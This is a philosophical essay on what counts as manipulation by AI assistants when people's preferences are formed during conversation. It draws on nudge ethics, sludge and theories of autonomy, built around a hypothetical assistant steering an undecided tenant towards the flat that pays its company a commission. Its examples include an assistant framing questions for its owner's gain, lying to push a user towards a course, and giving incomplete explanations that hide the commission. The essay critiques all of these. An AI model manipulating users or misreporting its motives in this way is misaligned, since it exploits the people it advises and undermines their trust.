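People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they could not have learned from behaviour alone. For example, someone who takes Ruth's regret about the feed as evidence that she preferred the course assumes that her regret is a more reliable sign of her preferences than her habit. Asking her directly also requires an assumption about which of her answers to trust.

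Observing a person's thoughts may help show what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who stays in a hand instead of folding. She might want the money and think her cards are better, or she might want to flatter her opponent by losing and think his cards are better. An observer could tell the difference by seeing whether she had been calculating the odds or studying her opponent's confidence, but only if the observer knew what those thoughts meant.

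They also suggest how to define manipulation once R is known. An AI *overrides* someone's reward function if it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour serves that function much worse than it would have in the best situation the AI could have arranged. But they point out that "there is no natural zero or default". An AI that leaves Ruth with her ordinary human weaknesses, when it could have made her perfectly rational, also counts as overriding her preferences. So even knowing everything she wants would not settle what to compare the AI's influence with.

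### Preferences about changing

Ruth might also have a view about which of her possible selves to become. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish a preference about one's own preferences, which they call a *meta-preference*, from a preference about how one's preferences form. Ruth may want to become someone who would rather learn Italian than watch videos, but still not want an assistant to change her by stealth.

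Platforms could ask about such preferences. Carroll and colleagues suggest Meta might ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, and have its recommender take the answer into account. Some people have opinions about being influenced. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that actively advances a position and tries to influence its users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions.

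Meta-preferences can conflict and change like other preferences. Franklin and colleagues note that people resolve such conflicts differently depending on their circumstances and how someone presents the issue. They also point out that some people think their true preferences emerge in emotional moments, not in calm reflection. Even economists' purified preferences therefore depend on a meta-preference for being a careful, well-informed chooser.

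Earlier preferences do help in the commission case. Ruth can be undecided between two flats and still be sure, before the conversation starts, that she doesn't want an adviser to tip the balance for a commission. The breakfast script goes against that preference whichever flat she takes. But this preference supports premise 1 only if we change the true preference from one about flats to one about how she decides.

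Researchers who study real conversations combine several baselines. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for cases in which AI distorted users' value judgements. It excludes people who changed their position after reflecting on the AI's view and feel that the new position represents their values, so this rule relies on their later preferences. The distortion must also be attributable to the AI, which requires some idea of what would have happened without it.

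### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* is the most ambitious attempt to put such standards together. They accept that an AI assistant will inevitably help to form its users' preferences, and ask how to govern that influence. The assistant tries to increase the user's well-being, subject to five constraints on how it may change her:

- *Inner coherence:* it must not create too much conflict between her immediate wants, her goals, her identity and her values.
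- *Reflective endorsement:* she must not be too dissatisfied with the whole course of events when she looks back at the end.
- *Bounded influence:* it must not move her preferences too far or too fast from where they would have gone under a baseline policy.
- *Epistemic integrity:* it must not increase her factual errors about matters that affect what she wants.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty:* the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

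Reflective endorsement relies on later preferences, while bounded influence relies on a comparison with a different course of events. Each can make up for a weakness in the other. If a feed turned Ruth into an enthusiast, she would endorse it afterwards, but its influence might exceed the limit.

To apply that limit, a designer must measure how far preferences have moved. One measure Kanwal and Tran allow is the sum of the sizes of the changes. Steering Ruth to the feed raises its value to her by 6 and lowers the value of the course by 3, for a total of 9. Steering her to the course moves one value by 3 and the other by 1, for a total of 4. A limit of 5 would permit the course and forbid the feed, as most people would probably want. In the version with the violin and the quiz app, however, the same limit would permit the app and forbid the violin. Kanwal and Tran leave the limit, the measure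 and the baseline open, and suggest that in education the baseline might be what a human tutor would do.

The breakfast script satisfies most of the constraints. It tells Ruth nothing false, she is happy with the flat, and her immediate wants and deeper values don't conflict more than before. Because she was almost evenly split between the two flats, a very small shift changed her choice, and any workable limit on influence would allow a shift that small. Only empowerment gives clear grounds for objecting to the script, since an assistant that knows she is undecided should be wary of hurrying her into a lease. The company also fails the framework's starting requirement, because it chose the script to increase its commission rather than her well-being. But if the two flats are about equally good for her, that failure does her very little harm.

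Judging influence then depends on what well-being means. Kanwal and Tran define the assistant's target as the person's "true experienced well-being", which covers both objective flourishing and the satisfaction of her preferences. They say the assistant can't observe this and has to estimate it from what she does and says. The definition seems to reintroduce a true standard, even though two of their axioms are that preferences change and that people construct them.

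The definition requires a fact about how well Ruth's life goes under each course of events. This fact isn't a true preference, since she need not have ranked the options before the assistant spoke to her, but the earlier difficulties still apply to it. Part of it is how well her preferences are satisfied, which depends on which preferences are used, and the feed scores better if they are the ones she ends up with. The other part is flourishing, which could count against the feed, but somebody has to decide what flourishing is and how much it weighs against an 8. Estimating either part from her behaviour requires the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their framework leaves alignment underdetermined until someone adds further commitments about which changes are improvements.

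With those commitments in place, an assistant could use the target to decide what to aim for, but the target would be a strange test for manipulation. Suppose Italian really is better for Ruth, and the assistant gets her to enrol by falsely telling her that her new employer expects it. Although the assistant has led her towards her true well-being, Kanwal and Tran can still object that the lie violates epistemic integrity. But that constraint concerns how the assistant changed her mind and doesn't depend on where she ought to have ended up.

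## Nudge ethics as a standard

Purified, earlier and later preferences are all proposed substitutes for the true preference that Ruth lacks. The best-known defence of nudging starts from the premise that people often lack a true preference, and is about how someone who can't avoid influencing a choice should influence it.

### The cafeteria argument

Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, imagine the director of a cafeteria who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She could put first whatever would make them best off, order the food at random, try to make them as obese as possible, or give them what they would choose on their own. Opponents of paternalism favour the last of these. Sunstein and Thaler think it is often impossible, for roughly these reasons:

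1. The director has to put the food in some order.
2. The order changes what customers choose.
3. So where the order matters, customers' true preferences "do not formally exist".
4. So she can't find the right order by asking what they would choose on their own.
5. Nobody would recommend harming customers or leaving the order to chance.
6. So she may as well choose the order that makes them best off.

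Another of their examples shows that step 3 doesn't follow from step 2, because a default can matter even when everyone has a preference. The University of Chicago let its staff pay for parking out of untaxed income, and made this the default. As far as Sunstein and Thaler could tell, every employee preferred this arrangement. But they suspect that if staff had needed to return a form to get it, many, probably including Sunstein and Thaler themselves, would have lost the form in their offices and gone on paying more.

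Sunstein and Thaler's more careful version of step 3 applies only within limits. Most people wouldn't save 99% of their income whatever the default, but many have no firm view about how much to save within a more ordinary range. This is the moderate claim about constructed preferences, and it is enough for the argument to apply to Ruth.

Step 5 dismisses chance too quickly. A random order still influences each customer, but nobody has chosen the direction of that influence. If Ruth's assistant tossed a coin to decide whether to open with breakfast or with travelling time, the company's commission would have no effect on which question Ruth heard first. Sunstein and Thaler also use "paternalism" in two ways. They define it as an attempt to influence people's choices for their own good, but they show only that a planner's decisions will unavoidably affect what people choose, which can happen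 without the director trying to influence anyone.

### Conditions for an acceptable nudge

The cafeteria argument doesn't give the director a free hand. Sunstein and Thaler want people to be able to opt out, ideally at trivial cost. In their 2008 book *Nudge* they say that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves", and they adopt a publicity principle from the philosopher John Rawls, under which a government should not use a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. An acceptable nudge therefore has to meet three conditions:

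- It makes people better off, as judged by themselves.
- It is easy to avoid.
- Whoever uses it could defend it openly.

Thaler and Sunstein use these conditions to decide when nudging is justified, which is part of the evaluation question. But someone who wants to replace premise 1 could also use them to identify manipulation, by counting a way of shaping choices as manipulative if it fails at least one condition.

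### Better off, as judged by themselves

The first condition relies on people's own judgement about what is better for them, but according to the cafeteria argument, they have no settled judgement. In their short companion article *Libertarian Paternalism*, Thaler and Sunstein (2003) recognise that this is circular, because if people's choices depend on the starting point, a planner can't select the starting point by asking what people choose. They suggest some indirect tests, such as preferring the arrangement that the fewest people opt out of.

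Their car insurance example shows that this test may reveal little. In New Jersey, the default policy was cheap and gave drivers no right to sue, and about 20% paid more to get that right. In Pennsylvania, the default policy included the right and cost more, and 25% rejected it. New Jersey's default does slightly better on the test because fewer drivers rejected it, but the figures mainly suggest that most drivers keep whatever policy they start with.

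In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) later separated the easy cases from the hard ones. Luke wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages. Ted wants to stop smoking, and gruesome pictures on the packet help him. Both men wanted the result beforehand and are glad of it afterwards. Thomas is unsure whether to have a risky operation. He agrees if his doctor recommends it and stresses what he could lose by refusing, but declines if the doctor recommends against it and stresses what he could lose by going ahead. In both cases he thinks he is better off.

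Sunstein accepts that the condition doesn't determine what Thomas's doctor should say, and that someone has to consider Thomas's welfare directly. He still thinks the condition is useful because it rules out nudges that people end up disliking. It would forbid steering Ruth into a flat she came to hate but permit steering her into either of the two flats she likes, so the breakfast script meets the condition.

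Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, doubts that the condition restricts nudgers even that much. He imagines that Thomas agrees to the operation and then, shortly before it, reads a medical website that presents the same facts the other way round. Thomas may now wish he had refused. His opinion of the nudge, like his original choice, depends on how the options are presented to him. To settle whether the nudge made Thomas better off by his own judgement, Sunstein would have to say which of his two judgements counts.

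Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, agrees that purified preferences are the wrong standard if people construct their preferences while choosing. He relies instead on rules of thumb about prudent choices, such as saving for retirement and eating healthily. A cafeteria manager can't know whether displaying salad more prominently will benefit a particular customer, but the change will do little harm and probably help many. These rules are a sensible basis for public policy, and they would also be grounds for objecting to a chatbot that talked people out of their pensions. But Hausman's standard gives no more guidance than Sunstein's on choices like Ruth's, because no rule of thumb settles whether a balcony is worth eighty extra minutes of travel a day.

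### Nudges that change what people value

*As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) finds the same indeterminacy in life-changing decisions, where people might be happy with the result whatever they chose. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) tries to repair the condition for such cases, using the example of a government that nudges childless people to adopt.

In one version, someone values a childless life at 12 and life as a parent at 8. If a nudge leads them to adopt, they will come to value parenthood at 128, so they will be glad of the nudge even though it went against what they wanted. Requiring that they favour the result both before and after would rule out this nudge, but it would allow the one in a second version. There, someone values parenthood at 128 and a childless life at 120, and adopting would lower these values to 12 and 8. This person prefers parenthood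 at both times, yet the nudge leads to a life they value at 12 when they could have had one they valued at 120.

Pettigrew therefore averages the values of a person's present and future selves, using the weights that the person gives to each. Suppose the present self counts for three quarters. The value of adopting is then:

First version: (3/4 × 8) + (1/4 × 128) = 38, against 12 for staying childless

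Second version: (3/4 × 128) + (1/4 × 12) = 99, against 120 for staying childless

After adopting, the person repeats the comparison with the weights they have then, and the nudge is legitimate only if adopting comes out ahead both times. With these numbers, the government may nudge the first person to adopt but not the second.

Whether the nudge passes for the first person depends heavily on how enthusiastic they will become. Because 128 is far larger than the other numbers, the nudge passes the earlier comparison if the future self gets any weight above one thirtieth. The same reasoning can excuse an assistant that gets Ruth hooked on short videos. She values the feed at 2 now and would value it at 8 later, while an evening of doing nothing is always worth 3. With Pettigrew's illustrative weights, the feed is worth (3/4 × 2) + (1/4 × 8) = 3.5, so the nudge passes if she would otherwise have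 done nothing. It fails only if she gives her future self a weight of one sixth or less. She might well do so, since Pettigrew allows people to discount future selves whose values seem alien to them.

Many people have never decided how much weight to give their future selves. Pettigrew would let a government nudge them only if it had strong evidence of how they would decide. Without such evidence, he objects that the nudge lets the government shape its citizens' goals, and he suggests that this objection may extend to any actor with great power over people's lives. A company whose assistant advises millions of undecided people might be such an actor. The objection depends on who is influencing people and how much power they have, so it does not require a baseline.

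### Bumping into people on a train

Some defenders of nudges argue that because nobody can present a choice neutrally, it isn't manipulative to choose the presentation deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Jones is travelling to a job interview on a subway train so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into other passengers. One of them is a rival for the job, and Jones deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes, making him late. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse Jones for bumping his rival off the train on purpose.

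Similarly, an assistant has to open with some question, but that doesn't excuse opening with breakfast to earn a commission. The two cases differ in that Jones's rival clearly wanted to stay on the train, whereas Ruth had no preference between the flats. A closer parallel is a passenger who is about to get off and doesn't mind which of two doors he uses. Jones leans on him so that he leaves by the door beside a coffee stall, because the stall pays Jones for each customer. This is far less serious, and the passenger may enjoy his coffee, but Jones has still used him.

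The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch (2010) explain what is wrong with such influence without referring to what the target wanted. They write that calculated shaping of choices "still imposes the will of one agent on another", even if chance would have influenced the person just as strongly (quoted by Collins in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*). They admit that an honest argument may succeed because of the speaker's smile or air of authority, but they see a great difference between trying to give reasons and trying to get a result. In another passage, quoted by Gingerich (2015), they say that attempts to undermine people's control over their own deliberation are on the face of it as threatening to liberty as open coercion.

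Their explanation fits the breakfast script well. It is less convincing for a doctor who has to describe an operation by either its survival rate or its death rate, and picks the one she thinks will lead the patient to the better decision. She too is deliberately shaping a choice. Hausman has since defended some paternalistic nudges, so he evidently doesn't think the objection rules them all out.

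### How easy a nudge is to resist

Easy avoidance is meant to protect people from being controlled. The philosopher Yashar Saghai (2013) defines this more exactly: an influence leaves someone substantially in control if she could easily avoid doing what it steers her towards, supposing she didn't want to do it. A customer who dislikes salad can walk past it to the chips, so the cafeteria display leaves her in control, but hiding the chips in the basement might not.

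This test is useful for people who know what they want. If Ruth were set on the small flat, she could ignore the question about breakfast and say so. But she is undecided, and the question works by making her want the large flat. She could still easily turn the large flat down if she didn't want it, so the script passes Saghai's test, even if it succeeds with nearly every undecided tenant.

Pettigrew points out that this may be typical. In an experiment on the advantage of coming first, people chose the first option when they had no strong prior preference. If nudges work mainly on such people, anyone with a reason to resist a nudge will often find it easy to do so.

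A conversation also makes "easy to avoid" harder to measure. A customer can walk past a fruit display, but an assistant can answer each refusal with a new suggestion. Each suggestion takes only a few words to decline, but declining thirty is tiring. Applying the condition to an assistant would therefore mean counting the total effort of resisting over the whole conversation.

### Does telling people spoil the effect?

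Bovens (2008) writes in *The Ethics of Nudge* that the psychological mechanisms behind nudges "typically work better in the dark". He gives the example of people who buy an expensive radio with a new car, though they would never pay as much for it the next day. When someone points this out, they try to be more consistent. Some refuse the radio at the dealer's, while others may conclude that they should be willing to buy it the next day too. Once they learn about the influence, they notice the conflict, but they still don't know which choice was right.

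Evidence on defaults suggests that nudges can still work when people know about them, so announcing a nudge may not make it harmless. In a study by Madrian and Shea, which Thaler and Sunstein describe, automatic enrolment raised the share of new employees who joined a pension plan at the start from 49% to 86%. Under such schemes, the employer tells employees that they will be in the plan unless they opt out, so they know about the default, though not necessarily why the employer chose it.

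Two experiments tested fuller disclosure. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues had people fill in a hypothetical form about their end-of-life medical care, with some answers already selected. The researchers told them about the default either beforehand or afterwards and let them revise their answers, but the default still influenced their choices. In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), Bruns and colleagues used a default to raise donations towards cutting carbon emissions. They told some participants that the default might influence them, others what it was for, and others both. None of these disclosures significantly changed the default's effect.

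These results make secrecy harder to justify, since a pension provider can apparently explain its default without losing much of the benefit. Disclosure also may not protect people from influence they would rather avoid. All three studies concern defaults, which can work through inertia or as implicit advice, and neither depends on secrecy. The studies don't show whether Ruth would resist the breakfast question if the assistant explained why it was asking.

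Requiring openness can still restrain the company. To meet the third condition, it would have to be willing to tell tenants, "We ask about breakfast first because people then take the flat that pays us a commission." Few companies would want to defend that in public. The breakfast script meets the first two conditions but fails the third, regardless of how Ruth ranks the flats.

The condition is less reliable as a definition. A shameless company might be willing to defend its script, so the defence has to be a good one, and judging that requires a further view about how to treat undecided people. An adviser might also be unwilling to repeat a blunt but honest remark in public, even though the remark manipulated no one.

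### Sludge

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein uses "sludge" to mean deliberately making an action harder than necessary to discourage people from choosing it, and he applies his proposed right against manipulation to sludge, among other practices. For example, a company uses sludge when it lets customers subscribe with one click but makes them phone to cancel.

Ruth's assistant could do the same by booking a viewing of the large flat immediately but asking for three months of payslips before it books the small one, although both landlords want payslips only when she applies. Even if she has no preference between the flats, anyone can compare the effort the assistant demands with the effort a booking requires. Sludge is therefore one of the few kinds of influence on undecided people that an outsider can detect without a theory of what they want.

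But sludge isn't always objectionable. Thaler and Sunstein suggest that a cafeteria might put desserts in a separate place, so that diners have to get up again to fetch one. This fits the definition because it makes dessert harder to get than necessary, to discourage people from eating it. They defend it because some diners would welcome the help in resisting temptation. Whether the extra walk helps or hinders diners then depends on what they want, and some may be as undecided about dessert as Ruth is about flats.

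### From the cafeteria to the conversation

Like the cafeteria director, an AI assistant has to use some words and put them in some order. But the director can arrange the counter in only one way at a time, whereas an assistant can take Ruth through the flats in both orders. One order still has to come first, but if her answer changes, she learns that she is close to undecided and that her next impression may settle the matter. An assistant that could easily have done this has a weaker excuse for using only the framing that suits its owner.

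The assistant can also ask Ruth what she cares about before describing anything. This helps if she has firm requirements, such as a limit on travelling time. It does not solve the problem of constructed preferences, because the questions can shape her answers. *The citizen choice architect* (Reijula and Hertwig, 2020) proposes that people use nudging techniques on themselves, which it calls self-nudging. If Ruth knows that balconies sway her too easily, she can ask the assistant to steer her by putting travelling times at the top of every listing.

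Finally, Ruth can ask the assistant why it began with breakfast, which she could not do with a salad bar. The answer is useful only if it is true and complete. The assistant might say, perhaps accurately, that mornings matter to many tenants, but leave out the commission. She has no way to check the answer from inside the conversation.

Other people are also less able to check on her behalf. Everyone in a cafeteria sees the same counter, so customers can compare what they saw and a journalist can photograph the desserts. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, compare online influence to billboards that follow people around and "change depending on who's looking at them". They treat personalisation and opacity as factors that make online manipulation worse. If an assistant writes a different opening for each tenant, the company may have no script to defend. Its managers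 might not know that the assistant mentions balconies more often to people who sound tired.

The company would then have to publicly defend what it trained the assistant to achieve and how tenants' choices turn out overall. Outside testers could pose as several thousand undecided tenants, vary which flat pays the commission, and count how often the assistant recommends that flat. This test could work even if no single conversation looked suspicious, and the testers wouldn't have to know which flat any real tenant preferred.

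## Autonomy as a standard

Suppose testers find that a company's assistant recommends whichever flat earns the company a commission. They still have to explain how it wronged Ruth, who likes both flats. A natural answer is that the company took over a decision that was hers to make. Philosophers would say that it undermined her *autonomy*, or self-rule. If manipulation is influence that undermines autonomy, premise 1 is false, because someone can take over Ruth's decision without leading her away from anything she already preferred.

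The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomous people as acting on desires and considerations that belong to their authentic selves, instead of ones simply imposed from outside. Accounts of autonomy often include *competency* conditions, which require abilities such as rational thought and self-control, and *authenticity* conditions, which require that the desires a person acts on are her own. Ruth thinks clearly throughout the conversation about breakfast, so if she lacks autonomy, it must be because her desire for the large flat is not authentic.

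A desire could be authentically Ruth's without being a true preference she had all along. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about whether autonomy has to express a "true" self at all. There are three main accounts of what would make a desire hers.

### What makes a desire one's own

On the *hierarchical* account, which Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin developed, a desire is a person's own if she endorses it. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to act on that craving. If she smokes anyway, she isn't governing herself. Ruth is content to act on her desire for the large flat, so she counts as autonomous whatever produced that desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* points out that strict versions of this view would also call an addict autonomous if she had no objection to her addiction. Dworkin avoided this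 kind of result by also requiring that a person's deliberation be free of manipulation by others. That is a reasonable condition for autonomy, but it can't help define manipulation because it already relies on the concept.

John Christman's *historical* account is based on how the person came to have the desire. The desire is her own if she would not reject that process after considering it. Ruth might well reject the process if she learned about the commission.

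*Relational* accounts require actual independence from other people, whether or not the person minds being dependent. Marina Oshana and Natalie Stoljar, among others, hold that a person isn't autonomous if others constrain how she forms her desires and plans. Political philosophers in the republican tradition have a similar worry about *domination*, which is having unchecked power over someone, even if it is used kindly. Marianna Capasso takes a republican approach to digital manipulation in Jongepier and Klenk's collection.

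The accounts disagree about Ruth. Suppose the breakfast question makes her want the large flat, and she is happy to want it. Whether she is autonomous may then depend on why the assistant asked that question first:

| Why breakfast came first | Hierarchical | Historical | Relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant tossed a coin, which Ruth wouldn't mind | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
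| The company wanted a commission, and Ruth would object if she knew | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| The company wanted a commission, and Ruth wouldn't mind if she knew | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not autonomous |

The hierarchical account leaves out the company's role, which makes it as lenient as judging influence by later preferences. The historical account explains how two conversations with identical words can differ, but it makes the verdict depend on how easy-going Ruth is. A company could learn to use its script only on tenants who wouldn't mind it.

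The relational account also protects those tenants, but it has drawbacks. Someone may freely and thoughtfully join a religious order in which others will direct most of her life. If joining means she is no longer autonomous, autonomy no longer seems neutral between different ideas of a good life. Domination is also a feature of a relationship rather than of a particular influence. A company that could steer Ruth at will but never has may dominate her, but it hasn't yet manipulated her.

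### Hidden influence

Raz's description of manipulation as influence that "perverts the way" a person reaches decisions suits an autonomy standard, because it doesn't mention what she decides. The breakfast script seems to fit the description, since it interferes with how Ruth weighs the flats. But we can't use the description to identify manipulation unless we know what counts as perverting the way someone decides. If every influence other than a reason counts, then graphic pictures that discourage texting while driving are manipulative, and so is asking someone to imagine having done to her what she is about to do to someone else.

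Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) offer a more definite test. They define manipulation as *hidden influence*, meaning influence that people aren't consciously aware of and "couldn't easily become aware of". The breakfast script fits this definition well, because Ruth couldn't learn from the conversation that the order of the questions matters. The definition doesn't require her to have any ranking of the flats. It also explains why manipulation would threaten her autonomy, since she can't critically examine an influence she doesn't notice.

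Open manipulation is a problem for this view. Suppose the letting agent tells Ruth that he gave up his Saturday to show her round and that his daughter missed her swimming lesson. Ruth knows what he is doing, but she feels guilty and signs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation points out that guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are rather hard to miss. Some philosophers reply that manipulators hide their intentions, even if their influence is obvious. Gregory Whitfield requires only that the intentions be deniable, and the agent could claim that he was just making conversation. But a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone isn't hiding his intention and could hardly deny it.

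Some hidden influences seem harmless. A nurse may ask a child about his dog to distract him from a needle, and a host may seat a shy guest next to someone talkative. Shlomo Cohen accepts that much of the hidden influence that smooths social life is manipulation, and concludes that manipulation is not typically bad. A defender of the hidden-influence view could agree, but then calling an assistant manipulative would no longer be much of a criticism.

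Constructed preferences make this problem worse. If people seldom notice how wording and order affect what they want, almost every conversation about a finely balanced choice contains a hidden influence, even one that starts with breakfast because of a coin toss. The hidden-influence view may therefore imply that nearly all influence on such choices is manipulation, whereas the argument from constructed preferences implies that none of it is.

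Susser and his colleagues write of "imposing" a hidden influence, which suggests that someone has to intend it. The coin toss would then not count as manipulation. But Jongepier and Klenk (2022) observe in *Online manipulation* that if manipulation requires intention and technology can't have intentions, then technology can only be an instrument of somebody else's manipulation. If the assistant had found by trial and error that breakfast works, and nobody at the company knew, the definition might not apply.

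Alan Strudler's condition is narrower. He thinks changing someone's behaviour is manipulation if the method works "only because the person is unaware" of it. Researchers can test this by explaining an influence to some people and not to others. In the experiments on disclosed defaults, the explanation made little difference, so those defaults don't meet Strudler's condition. He doesn't claim the condition covers every kind of manipulation, and a guilt trip clearly falls outside it. The breakfast script would meet it only if tenants who heard about the commission stopped following the assistant's lead.

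### When the endorsement has the same source

Both the hierarchical and the historical accounts rely on Ruth's judgement of her own desires. But the conversation that gave her a desire may also have influenced how she judges it. Talking about Sunday breakfast might lead her to think of herself as someone who doesn't let work run her life. She would then want the large flat and approve of wanting it, and both attitudes would have the same source. This leads to a well-known objection:

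1. Ruth's desire for the large flat is her own only if she endorses it.
2. Her endorsement can't make the desire her own if the endorsement itself is not her own.
3. By the same reasoning, the endorsement is her own only if she endorses it too.
4. So she would need a further endorsement, and another after that, without end.

Adding levels of endorsement doesn't help, because one conversation can affect them all. Sincerity doesn't help either, because participants in the choice blindness experiments sincerely defended choices they had not made. Frankfurt required endorsement to be wholehearted, which would end the regress in practice, because a wholehearted person has no doubts left. But a skilled persuader may also produce wholeheartedness.

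Christman responds by examining the history of the desire instead of adding another level. He also requires that nothing distort the person's reflection on that history. Ruth might meet this condition if a friend told her about the commission a week after the conversation. She would then learn a fact about the company, which doesn't depend on how she feels about balconies.

But somebody still has to decide what counts as a distortion. Suppose the assistant has spent months telling Ruth that all advice is biased and that only naive people mind it. When she hears about the commission, she shrugs. To judge whether her reaction is distorted, we first have to decide whether those months educated or manipulated her. Bernheim and Rangel had the same difficulty when they excluded situations in which the chooser is manipulated.

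Other philosophers treat autonomy as a continuing ability to revise one's attitudes. On this view, Ruth's desires can come from anywhere, as long as she can assess them against her other beliefs and desires and change her mind if she finds good reason to. This avoids the regress, because no endorsement has to be final or free from outside influence. Indoctrination undermines autonomy by making people unable to question what they have learned, and an assistant could do something similar by discouraging Ruth from asking anyone else.

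The breakfast script leaves this ability intact. Ruth can reconsider as carefully as she likes, but her reasons don't settle which flat to take, so she may never find a good reason to change her mind. At most, this account can object to hurrying her into a lease before she has thought about the flats in the other order. Some philosophers also think the account asks too much. They hold that people can act autonomously on desires so central to who they are that they could not bring themselves to resist them, as many parents do when they care for a child.

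### Nobody creates herself

A similar regress arises when we trace attitudes back to earlier ones. In *Autonomy and the Paradox of Self-Creation* (2005), Noggle considers the idea that an attitude can be authentic only if it derives from another authentic attitude. Abdullayeva sets out his argument against it in *Educating for Autonomy* (2020). Children don't choose their first attitudes, so on this view neither those attitudes nor any that develop from them can be authentic. The only way to avoid this would be for a self to create itself, but it would have to exist before it was created. Noggle therefore rejects the idea and allows authentic attitudes to develop from ones that were not.

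He thinks that a child's self emerges gradually from a psychological "soup". Some attitudes become a stable core, while others, such as a taste for certain foods, continue to change easily with new information. When core attitudes change, it is usually to resolve a tension among them. John Stuart Mill, for example, learned utilitarianism from his father and Jeremy Bentham, became depressed, and later recommitted to it based on his own experience. Changes like this preserve authenticity because the new self continues the old one, unlike when a brain injury replaces someone's values overnight.

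A preference that Ruth constructed during a conversation with an AI can still be her own if it grew out of things she already cared about. Both flats appeal to things she already cares about, so a preference for either would be authentic. Noggle's account could be used to object if the assistant gave her an obsession with balconies that had nothing to do with her other values, but not to object to the breakfast script.

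Noggle discusses the case of Olivia, who grows up in a patriarchal society believing that women are naturally subservient, and whose deepest wish is to be a housewife. He deplores how her upbringing stifled her but accepts that, on his view, her attitudes are authentic, because she had no earlier self for them to displace. Abdullayeva objects that if Olivia could never resist her desire to be submissive, she doesn't control her own life. She would call a child's first attitudes neither authentic nor inauthentic until the child can relate to them.

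Their disagreement matters for children who grow up talking to an AI system every day. On Noggle's view, the core attitudes that the system helps to form will be authentically the children's own. Any objection to its influence would have to rest on something else, such as whether they can still question those attitudes as adults.

Adults sometimes try to acquire values they don't yet have, and these need not follow from their old ones. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) suggests that such a change can still be the person's own work if it depends on the values they are aiming for rather than those they began with. Suppose Ruth wants to learn to love opera and asks her assistant to help. She may be bored for months, and her values will have changed by the time she loves it, but she chose the direction of that change. The same argument wouldn't justify an assistant turning her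 into someone who loves a feed of short videos, because she never aimed to become that person.

### Does manipulation take the choice away?

Sarah Buss (2005) argues that our duty not to manipulate people has relatively little to do with autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her argument has two parts. First, she points out that a manipulator normally leaves the choice to the person he manipulates and relies on her to make it. The company, for instance, needs Ruth to choose the large flat and sign the lease. Second, she denies that an autonomous person would rationally refuse to be subject to manipulation. She thinks manipulation and deception are everywhere in human relationships and are often harmless or even valuable. Her best-known example is romantic love, which people often cultivate with a good deal of manipulation. If Buss is right, we can't identify manipulation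 by a loss of autonomy.

Defenders of autonomy can reply that making a choice is not the same as governing oneself. A person with false beliefs still chooses, but she is less able to achieve the ends she has set herself. This clearly applies if the assistant lies about damp, and it applies less obviously to the breakfast script. Ruth has no false beliefs about either flat, but she wrongly believes the assistant is only trying to help her find the one that suits her. One of her ends is to get disinterested advice, and the company is preventing that.

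They can also reply that the kinds of manipulation an autonomous person would accept, such as those that romance requires, are not wrongful. They would then need to explain which kinds an autonomous person would accept. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, which vary between relationships. She also thinks that autonomy is less central in close personal relationships, although it still puts important limits on them. Two people who are dating expect some strategic charm, and both can use it. Ruth has not agreed to anything like that with an adviser.

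Manipulation can increase a person's autonomy. A teacher might manipulate a student into taking a class that makes her better at thinking critically and opens up new careers. A defender of the autonomy standard can say that the teacher undermined the student's autonomy over that decision, even though the class gave her more autonomy later. The standard then has to apply to particular decisions, not to a person's life as a whole. This prevents a company from excusing a manipulative script by pointing to everything its assistant has taught people.

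### From the doctor to the daily adviser

Medicine has long faced a version of this problem, because doctors need their patients' consent. Slovic describes an argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean (1991) about the shift from patients delegating authority to doctors to *shared decision making*, in which the doctor provides information and counselling and the patient has primary responsibility for the decision. This is meant to respect the patient's autonomy, and it also protects the doctor from the charge of imposing a treatment.

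MacLean argues that the rationale for this model fails if people construct their preferences while a doctor is informing them, framing the options and asking what they want. The doctor is then helping to form the preference she defers to. MacLean thinks she should help form it consciously, but in a way that avoids domination. He offers no simple guidelines, except that the process has to be more involved and interactive than usual.

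A doctor who knows that her words will affect what a patient wants is acting consciously when she speaks. An AI adviser that Ruth talks to every day is in a similar position, and saying that it only gives her information would be a poor excuse. Much of the responsibility would fall on the developer, who can measure how different ways of opening a conversation change people's choices. Where there is no good reason to prefer one opening, the developer can pick one at random or let Ruth choose.

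Avoiding domination depends less on what the assistant says than on how much power the company has. A patient who distrusts her doctor can get a second opinion, and professional bodies can discipline doctors who abuse their position. Ruth would need similar protection. She should know who funds the assistant and be able to switch to another without losing years of records, and someone outside the company should check how the assistant influences people. The company's promise to use its influence kindly would not be enough, because the company could break it without her noticing.

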